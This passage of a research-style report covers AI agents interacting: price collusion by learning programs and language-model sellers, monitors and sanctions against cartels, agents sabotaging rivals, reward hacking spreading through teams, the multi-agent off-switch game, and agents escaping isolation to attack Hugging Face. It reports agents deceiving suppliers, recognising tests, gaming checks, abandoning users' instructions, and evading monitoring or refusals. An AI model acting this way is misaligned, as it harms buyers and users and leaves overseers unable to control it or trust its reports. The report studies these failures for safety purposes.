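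Higher cooperation rates are not always better, because strangers may exploit a generous agent, as they did the prosocial agents in the first Melting Pot study. No other agent in Perrault and Wilder's simulation tried to exploit Claude Fable 5.1, so the experiment did not test whether the model would protect itself.

### The case against another prisoner's dilemma

Cecilia Tilli argues that tests like these offer little evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay from November 2025, she gives four reasons:

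1. The games are too simple for their results to carry over to real situations. In more complicated scenarios, it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
2. Agents respond strongly to framing, and their training data probably includes the classic games.
3. Current agents pursue goals weakly. One that cooperates only because it fails to notice a chance to gain may stop once it becomes more competent.
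4. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and these games look like tests.

Later results support much of this. Bin Tareaf's experiments show the effects of wording and memory, and the models' contributions to Huynh and colleagues' pool at zero risk served no sensible goal. Perrault and Wilder searched samples of 400 responses from each model for any mention of a test or simulation. GLM 5.3 mentioned one in 19 per cent of ordinary responses and in 46 per cent of responses to prompts that said it was a test. More than half of the responses to those prompts did not mention the test, so an agent's failure to mention one is weak evidence that it has not noticed.

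Her third reason has become less convincing. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in the last round looks strategic, and the newer models in de Melo and colleagues' study could distinguish a game with a conflict of interest from one without. Agents' choices in a game are more informative when the agents pursue goals more competently, though such agents may also be better at recognising that they are being tested.

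Tilli proposes that researchers study particular properties of agents instead. They would measure how far an agent has each property, and separately find out how that property affects what happens when agents interact. Piatti and colleagues' finding that universalisation helps preserve a fishery is an example of the second kind of work. Her list, which grew out of a 2025 workshop, has 27 properties in five groups:

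| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Basic motivations | Altruism, spite, how much the agent values later rewards |
| Understanding itself and others | Predicting how others will respond, judging whom to trust |
| Communication and commitment | Keeping promises at a cost, persuasion, threats, deception |
| Norms | Recognising and following a group's norms, penalising those who break them |
| Strategy | Pursuing goals, finding outcomes that benefit everyone, resisting exploitation |

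The effects of these properties depend on the situation, so the list does not sort them into good and bad. For example, an agent that always keeps its promises is a better business partner but also a more dependable member of a price cartel. Tilli also distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do, because an agent may be able to deceive without being inclined to.

Studying one property at a time lets researchers test it in many tasks, some of which may be harder to recognise as tests. It also avoids treating cooperativeness as a single trait. Affonso found that models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining.

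### What scenario tests can still show

Some failures appear only when particular agents meet. Groups usually failed when they combined a model that pays exactly its share with one that misses one payment in ten, though the first seems reliable on its own and the second only slightly less so. Researchers could have predicted this from the two habits only if they already knew that the last payment mattered. In the Concordia contest, the leading entry lost its position when its co-players changed. Smith and colleagues tried to predict scores from each entry's estimated abilities, but for some entries the predictions were worse than guessing that entry's average score.

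Tilli would use simulations to check predictions about how agents with known properties will behave together, not as the basis for judging agents. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), a later version of her argument, adds properties that an agent has only in relation to others, which brings the two approaches closer.

Her objections apply most strongly to studies that report a single cooperation rate, and less to experiments that change one feature of a game and measure the response. Huynh and colleagues varied the risk to test whether the stakes affect agents' choices, and Perrault and Wilder varied who would see an agent's choice to test whether reputation affects it. Both studies still used artificial settings, and agents may respond differently when real money or real people are involved.

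Sydney Levine, a psychologist who studies moral judgement, and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies how cultures evolve, plan to combine the approaches. Their project, Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), will measure how reliably agents reason about rules and agreements, then test populations of agents in more lifelike simulations. Consistency is one concern because, in earlier work that the project cites, four frontier models changed their judgements in up to 22 per cent of cases when given the same moral considerations in a different order.

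## When does cooperation among agents harm others?

Cooperation can harm people outside the group, as when sellers agree to keep prices high. Besides such collusion, Dafoe and colleagues named exclusion and coercion as possible downsides of cooperative ability. They also warned that some cooperative skills are closely related to coercive ones, and that learning to cooperate may be hard to separate from learning to coerce and compete.

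The recognition routine used by the Melting Pot contest's winners helped their agents both to live peacefully together and to attack outsiders, and Press and Dyson's construction yields both tit-for-tat and extortion. A price cartel also needs much the same skills as a well-run fishery, because its members must notice when someone breaks the arrangement, respond, and later forgive. But restraint in a fishery leaves more fish for everyone, whereas buyers in a market benefit only if sellers compete instead of holding back.

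### A price agreement worked by hand

Three sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. In every round, 100 buyers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, dividing equally if prices are tied, and nobody will pay more than 14. If all three charge 14, they share a profit of 400 and each gets about 133. If one seller then charges slightly less, it gets every buyer and a profit of almost 400. If the sellers keep undercutting one another, the price falls close to 10 and none of them earns much.

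Now suppose that the game repeats with discount factor γ, and that once any seller undercuts, everyone charges 10 for ever and earns no further profit. Keeping the price at 14 is worth 133/(1 − γ) to each seller, and undercutting is worth 400, so the high price holds if γ is at least 2/3. With n sellers, the condition is γ ≥ 1 − 1/n. This condition does not depend on the mark-up, so sellers must be as patient to sustain an agreed price of 11 as to sustain one of 14.

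If rivals take k rounds to react, the undercutter earns 400 in each of those rounds, and the condition for three sellers becomes γᵏ ≥ 2/3.

| Market | Lowest γ that supports the high price |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, reaction after one round | 0.50 |
| Three sellers, reaction after one round | 0.67 |
| Three sellers, reaction after two rounds | 0.82 |
| Three sellers, reaction after five rounds | 0.92 |
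| Ten sellers, reaction after one round | 0.90 |

Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes lets sellers respond to a price cut sooner, which makes a high price easier to sustain. Sellers also do not need to punish undercutting forever. If the discount factor γ is 0.95, a price war of three rounds is enough to make undercutting unprofitable for three sellers.

### Q-learning sellers

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether independent learners would find such arrangements on their own. Two Q-learning programs repeatedly chose from 15 prices. Buyers had different tastes, so the cheaper seller attracted more of them but not all. Each program received both prices from the previous round and updated its estimates by the same rule as the warehouse robot. The programs chose prices at random at first, then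 did so less and less often. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers obtained:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, Δ ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. To find out what kept prices high, the experimenters forced one trained program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut reduced the undercutter's discounted profits, typically by 3 to 4 per cent.

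| Market | Share of possible extra profit |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Trained sellers paired with new rivals | About 20% at first |

In the last row, as in Hanabi cross-play, the way each pair had learned to coordinate did not work with new partners. The new pairs recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time.

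With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds of training to settle, or several years if each round lasted a few minutes. Prices began to rise well before then. A firm could also do some of the training in a simulator, but the results with new rivals suggest that this training would only partly carry over to a real market.

### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in real prices. Pricing software that learns from experience became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and stations there must disclose their prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, summarise it in a shorter article with the same title.

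No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. They tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. If at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

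Stations that choose new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's head office may encourage adoption for reasons unrelated to conditions at a particular station. The researchers estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average.

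Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40 per cent compared with markets where no station adopted it. An earlier working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues estimated a 28 per cent rise in two-station markets where both stations adopted it.

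These comparisons count against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software just helps each station find a more profitable price. If that were so, stations without competitors should benefit too. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, the stations also became more likely to respond to a price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits a strategy of punishing price cuts, although competing sellers also match cuts.

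The study cannot show whether neighbouring stations used the same program. If they did, a single supplier with data from all of them could have coordinated their prices without the programs having to learn to collude. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

### Collusion or incomplete learning?

Prices may stay high because a pricing program stops exploring before it discovers that undercutting is profitable, so high prices do not prove that sellers are punishing one another. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that some apparent collusion comes from imperfect exploration. It also cites proofs that other learning rules can reach the competitive outcome in certain markets where firms choose how much to produce.

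An earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak gives the objection some support. Their Q-learning firms restricted output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory and maximised only the current round's profit. Such firms cannot punish rivals or be deterred by punishment, yet they restricted output even more than the other firms did.

Calvano and colleagues ran the same check and got a different result. Without memory, their sellers earned only slightly more than the coarse list of prices would explain. When they lowered γ from 0.95 to 0.35, the sellers' share of the extra profit fell from 85 to 16 per cent. In about half of the runs with γ at 0.95, each seller's policy was a best reply to the other's. When the experimenters forced one seller to cut its price slightly, both sellers then charged even less than the cut price, as they would in a price war but not if prices were merely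 drifting back to a resting point.

Contrary to theory, the extra profit rose a little when γ fell below 0.35. Calvano and colleagues suspect that lowering γ also disrupted learning. The programs also rarely responded optimally to unusual prices. The experiments therefore show that simple learners can develop real punishment strategies, but not that every high price set by software depends on them.

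Buyers pay the same high prices whether sellers punish undercutting or have merely failed to learn, but the cause affects how long those prices last. If sellers have failed to learn, a firm with better software can profit by undercutting them, whereas punishment would take that profit away. The petrol study cannot distinguish the two causes because nobody outside the companies could see what the programs had learned.

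### Language models as sellers

Language models can begin to collude within a few rounds, rather than hundreds of thousands. In a pricing experiment from August 2026, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market, where each paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

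When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker than for the explicit agreements, because identical prices can also result from competition and Anthropic did not report how far above 10 they were.

Anthropic links the collusion to how alike its agents are. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so the differences that normally drive competition can disappear. This similarity may have made agreement easier, but it is not essential. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran two-firm markets and found about as much collusion between models from different companies as between copies of one model.

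### Vending-Bench Arena

The testing company Andon Labs has observed price agreements in a longer and less tidy simulation. In Vending-Bench Arena, language-model agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. They buy stock, set prices and can email one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. The set-up rewards ruthlessness, and in a later round the prompt included a threat to shut down agents that performed badly, according to *Andon Labs*, an unofficial summary of the company's tests for Anthropic.

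Newer models have not consistently colluded more or less than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors did. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also dealt with the other agents far more often, which gave it more opportunities to collude.

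Fable 5 also came close to coercion. It planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

These agreements can be fragile. In a simulated vending round reported in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, then sold below it (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). According to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, each bottle cost the agents $1.50, and they agreed to charge at least $2.15. Once the others had accepted, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

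The incentives were almost the same as in the worked example. If buyers choose the cheapest machine, an equal share of the market earns each of three sellers about 22 cents per buyer, while undercutting the others by a cent earns 64 cents. Opus accused Sol of manipulation, then matched the new price. Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that it penalise Opus, but the management never intervened. Breaking the agreement had so far saved customers only one cent a bottle.

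In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that these three newer models did not collude. However, all three deceived their suppliers, for instance by inventing price histories or keeping goods they had not paid for. They would have scored well on a test for cartels alone. The arena part of the study had only four games.

Good behaviour in such a test may also depend on the agent not recognising the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Andon Labs found Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in Vending-Bench and remembered details from the paper describing it. This was in the single-player version, which has no rivals to collude with, but a model that recognises that version could well recognise the one with rivals.

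### How well do the remedies work?

Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. Clark and Ershov point out that in most jurisdictions a company can legally adopt pricing software on its own, even if the programs then learn to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues' programs left no clear evidence, such as emails proposing a minimum price.

Both groups suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets, for example to see whether it punishes price cuts. Neither has measured how well this would work. Trained sellers kept only about 20 per cent of the possible extra profit when first paired with new rivals, so a test that pairs a program with an unfamiliar one might miss collusion with its usual competitors.

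Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did measure a remedy. In their simulated markets, two language-model firms decided in each round how much of two products to make. In earlier work by Lin and colleagues, such firms had divided the market, with each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- The firms had no rules against collusion.
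- The prompt contained a written ban on collusion, which nobody enforced.
- The firms operated under published rules with sanctions. A program watched their public output for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behaviour.

| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Rules with sanctions |
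|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more under it. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. As with contracts, the penalty must be larger if the enforcer misses some violations. In the three-seller example, where collusion brings each seller 133 a round, the penalty must be at least 533 if the enforcer detects collusion in one round out of four.

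Publishing the rules alone was not enough. The enforcer took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. It based sanctions on market concentration and specialisation, the same two features that determined the collusion score, so firms that learned to avoid those features would look honest. For example, if two firms each halved their output of every product, they would raise prices without raising the score. The fall in profits suggests that buyers gained something, but the fines caused part of that fall.

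Auditors can look for collusion in agents' messages as well as in their actions. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a shared task, such as dividing up software jobs or moving patients between hospitals, and let two of them talk in secret. The researchers measured *coalition advantage*, how much closer the pair came to its best possible rewards than the other agents came to theirs.

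| Change after adding the secret channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Messages looked clearly more collusive to an AI judge | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The first figure is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the channel had made no difference, the advantage would still have risen by chance in about half of the models. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate, apart from keeping their messages secret. But the gap between the two rows in the first column shows that a judge who reads only messages can miss an advantage that appears in the agents' actions. The reverse also happened when agents planned to collude but chose actions that gained them nothing.

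Nakamura and colleagues then had a language model read the private messages of agents told to collude. When the model found a coalition, it reported this on the public message board. Over 40 paired runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, though the uncertainty was large (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction was 0.7 to 6.1). In another experiment, adversarial agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable. The other agents accepted the claim in 8 of 40 cases, but in none once they could see a reliable record of the colleague's schedule.

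Some agents need closer supervision than others. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

The monitor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not it affected anyone else. In one example from the study, an agent that had not been told to collude suggests privately to a colleague that they choose different tasks to avoid duplicating work. If the colleague agreed, the rule would count their agreement as a coalition, even though it could help the whole team.

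## Can agents that are safe alone be unsafe together?

A cartel harms outsiders. Agents can also harm the people they work for, even if each agent does exactly what its own user wants. The argument has four steps:

1. Each agent serves its own user faithfully and competently.
2. The users' interests partly conflict, so the best action for one agent depends on what the others do.
3. Each agent chooses the best action it can, given what it expects from the others.
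4. Together, these choices can produce an outcome that every user likes less than another outcome that was available.

Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together even if none of them makes a mistake, as when the two faithful agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In other games, the problem is that the agents' choices are sensible separately but conflict with each other.

### Incompatible commitments

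Suppose two agents negotiate over whose user gets the first turn on a shared machine, with the payoffs of chicken. Going straight means insisting on the first turn, and swerving means giving way. Before they talk, each agent can commit to insisting, for instance by giving up its authority to accept anything less. If only one commits, the other sees this and gives way, so the committed agent's user gets 3 and the other user gets 1. If both commit at the same moment, neither can give way and both users get 0.

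Suppose that when neither agent binds itself, each insists half the time, which is worth 1.5 to each user. If the other agent binds itself with probability c, binding is worth 3(1 − c) and holding back is worth c + 1.5(1 − c). The two are equal when c is 0.6, so there is an equilibrium in which each agent binds itself with probability 0.6.

| | Agents cannot bind themselves | Agents can bind themselves |
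|---|---|---|
| Talks collapse | 25% | 40% |
| Average payoff to each user | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Each user would want their own agent to have this ability, but both users are worse off when both agents have it. A commitment that lapses if the other agent has also made a commitment would avoid the extra collapses. But an agent facing such a commitment does better if its own commitment has no such exception.

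In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the general argument. They built four environments in which simulated users share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

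A single agent also knows what every user has asked for, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of conflicting interests from those of difficulty sharing information. Both seem to matter, judging by the remedies that worked. Agents sharing a budget did better with a designated leader and clearly stated priorities. Agents placing food orders did better when they couldn't order until they had read their messages.

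### Three failures and seven risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures in groups of agents into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, such as Hanabi players with different conventions. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people do not want them to, as in a market.

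They also list seven risk factors, most of which can lead to more than one kind of failure. For example, private information can cause miscoordination between partners or conflict between rivals. The list may be incomplete, and the factors overlap. Most of the examples in the table come from other work.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents with private information misunderstand or deceive one another | A group holds all the facts it needs but never pools them |
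| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links changes the whole group | Defection takes over more often when short paths link the learners |
| Selection pressures | Training, or the way people choose agents, favours harmful behaviour | Owners keep the pricing programs that earn most, including those that collude |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Learners in matching pennies spiral away from equilibrium |
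| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make rigid ones | Two negotiators both bind themselves to insist |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Several agents each complete a harmless-looking part of an attack |
| Multi-agent security | Groups give attackers new openings | An attacker influences one agent, which then influences the rest |

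Hammond and colleagues conclude that giving each agent the right goals is not enough, and that tests of single agents will miss some dangers. In 2025 they described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, and much of their evidence came from older technology or small experiments. More direct evidence arrived in 2026.

### Three agents with contradictory instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same server software in a new programming language. Each copy was told to use a different language, so at most one could succeed. The copies did not know about one another at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

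With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Agents locked rivals out of their accounts, disguised their own software as another agent's, and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rivals' work. One agent, running on Claude Mythos Preview, reasoned that a lockout might harm "real colleagues" but weighed this against an endless conflict that would leave the software unusable.

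Anthropic sorted the conflicts into four groups by how they ended: by force, when one agent shut the others out; in passivity, when all but one gave up; in a truce that all three accepted; or not at all. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, whereas 98 per cent of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the misunderstanding and asked a person to step in.

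The 98 per cent figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some of them, an agent locked the others out before reversing this. In a real system, the lockout might already have done damage by then. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster, and that skill at carrying out tasks does not guarantee skill at coordinating.

A truce can also leave some users without what they asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions because of a bargain the agents had made among themselves.

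### When copies make the same mistake

Similarity between copies may have helped Anthropic's sellers to collude, and it also appears when agents have many actions to choose from. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In another, agents had to build something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

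Similar agents do not always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. As with the apples in Harvest, each agent had a reason to take more of a shared resource than the group could sustain. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the model and the prompt.

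Having several agents check the same work also protects less when they make similar mistakes. If each reviewer misses a dangerous error 10 per cent of the time, three reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated will all miss it once in a thousand times. But three copies that always make the same mistake will miss it one time in ten, so the second and third add nothing. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson therefore argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family.

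Groups can also reach worse decisions than one agent with the same information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. After discussion, most members of a Mythos 5 group chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for other models. The agents had no conflict of interest, but when groups chose wrongly, agents had either not mentioned what they alone knew or not persuaded the others.

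### How cheating spreads through a team

An agent that follows the rules when working alone may break them after seeing another agent do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to produce the faulty test's expected answer.

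Agents in teams could read a shared record of each other's code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem, plus a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A team record with one accepted cheat | 96% |
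| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Colleagues' influence accounts for only part of the rise from 7 to 96 per cent, because the sentence about acceptance raised cheating to 44 per cent even when an agent worked alone. A fairer comparison is between team records with no accepted cheat and those with one. That single cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

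Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the label as permission, which would explain why they copied identical code more often when it was labelled accepted. Agents can also learn a working method from the code, which would explain why many copied it even after a rejection. Both effects could occur together. Rejecting bad work therefore does not fully protect a team if the work stays where other agents can read it.

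Cheating could also spread without labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. In each network, one agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. On a second problem, the other agents never cheated in 3,055 submissions, so exposure does not always lead to imitation.

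Warnings worked best before the system accepted the cheat. In one experiment, after a colleague's warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if it was marked as accepted in the record. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team first.

The habit sometimes carried over to another problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with the figures falling to 39 per cent and 32 per cent respectively.

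One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. This may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments also covered only one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

### Harmful ideas were easier to stop

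*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker contagion for ideas that lead agents to pass them on. Six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one had instructions to spread a belief by sending messages. The beliefs ranged from fairly harmless ones, such as a deep concern for whales, to harmful ones, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. A language model rewrote the instructions over many generations to make them spread better.

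The harmful beliefs spread less well than the harmless ones. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to the belief in AI dominance, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. Beliefs also spread poorly when the first agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent. A short warning in the agents' instructions protected them almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that such ideas pose a "real but currently limited risk".

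The two studies' results may differ because the agents had different things to gain. A belief about AI dominance distracts a coding agent from its task, while Vaid's cheat helped agents pass. The warnings also came at different times, with Papadopoulos and colleagues giving theirs before agents encountered the idea. Anderson suggests another possible reason, which is that researchers may find it hard to invent the kinds of idea that would arise and spread in a large group.

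### Agents that accept correction alone

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, illustrates one reason an agent might choose to be corrigible. The agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. If it is unsure enough whether the person would like the result, waiting is best, because the person will usually allow good actions and stop bad ones.

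In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved that this reasoning can fail with two agents. In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and the same manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and gets 40 per cent of the first campaign's value plus 60 per cent of the second's. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes, and would approve a lone campaign worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time.

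Each cell shows what the first agent expects the firm to earn, followed by what the second expects. The two numbers differ because the agents hold different beliefs, although both want the firm to do well.

| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
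| **First agent switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent switches off, each agent prefers waiting, with an expected result of 0.49, to acting, at 0.48. Each is therefore corrigible alone. But if both plan to wait, the first agent can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. The second agent then prefers acting, at 0.10, to waiting, at 0.03. The only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random is for both to act. By their own estimates, both agents would have done better if both had waited.

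If an agent waits, the manager can run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The agent acts to prevent this, although neither agent has escaping control as a goal in itself.

The problem does not arise if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, because the other agent's choice then does not affect whether waiting is worthwhile. Any number of corrigible agents will then wait. Otherwise, an agent's decision depends on how much it expects its action to add once the other has acted. With the uncertainty and error rate used here, it waits if that amount is between −0.5 and 0.5. If it expects 0.4 from acting alone but the two actions together bring a bonus of 0.15, it expects to add 0.55 and acts without permission.

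The agents in the advertising example were only just corrigible to begin with, since 0.48 is close to the limit. Agrawal and colleagues report that similar failures occur with many other ways of combining the values. Their agents choose at the same time, cannot talk and do not revise their beliefs. Communication might help them agree to wait, but it could also let them mislead each other.

### The Hugging Face incident

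Agents can coordinate on a large scale without anyone planning it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a real incident from July 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

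Many of the agents had received impossible tasks, so they could pass only by cheating, much as in Vaid's experiments. METR found that the group reached goals that its members could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignments.

These agents may not have been safe before they met. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the others unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring for these evaluations and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests. METR's investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records.

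In another case that Anderson discusses, a hacking group used Claude to split a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to separate Claude agents. Neither the agents' refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring prevented this at first, because the harmful purpose was visible only when the tasks were viewed together.

### Each kind of training has its own hazard

Developers can try to prevent such failures by training agents together, but the rewards they choose affect which failures become more likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, different rewards can give agents very different incentives.

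| What training rewards | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own payoff | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| The pair's total payoff | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The agent's lead over the other | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

Rewarding agents for their combined payoff removes the dilemma, but rewarding each agent for its lead over the other makes the game zero-sum, so mutual cooperation is worth no more to them than mutual defection.

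Anderson expects a different hazard from each kind of training. *Team training* may teach agents to defer to a group even when the group is doing something wrong. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from an orchestrator played an important part in the Hugging Face incident. Agents under pressure to save time and words may also develop ways of communicating that people find hard to read.

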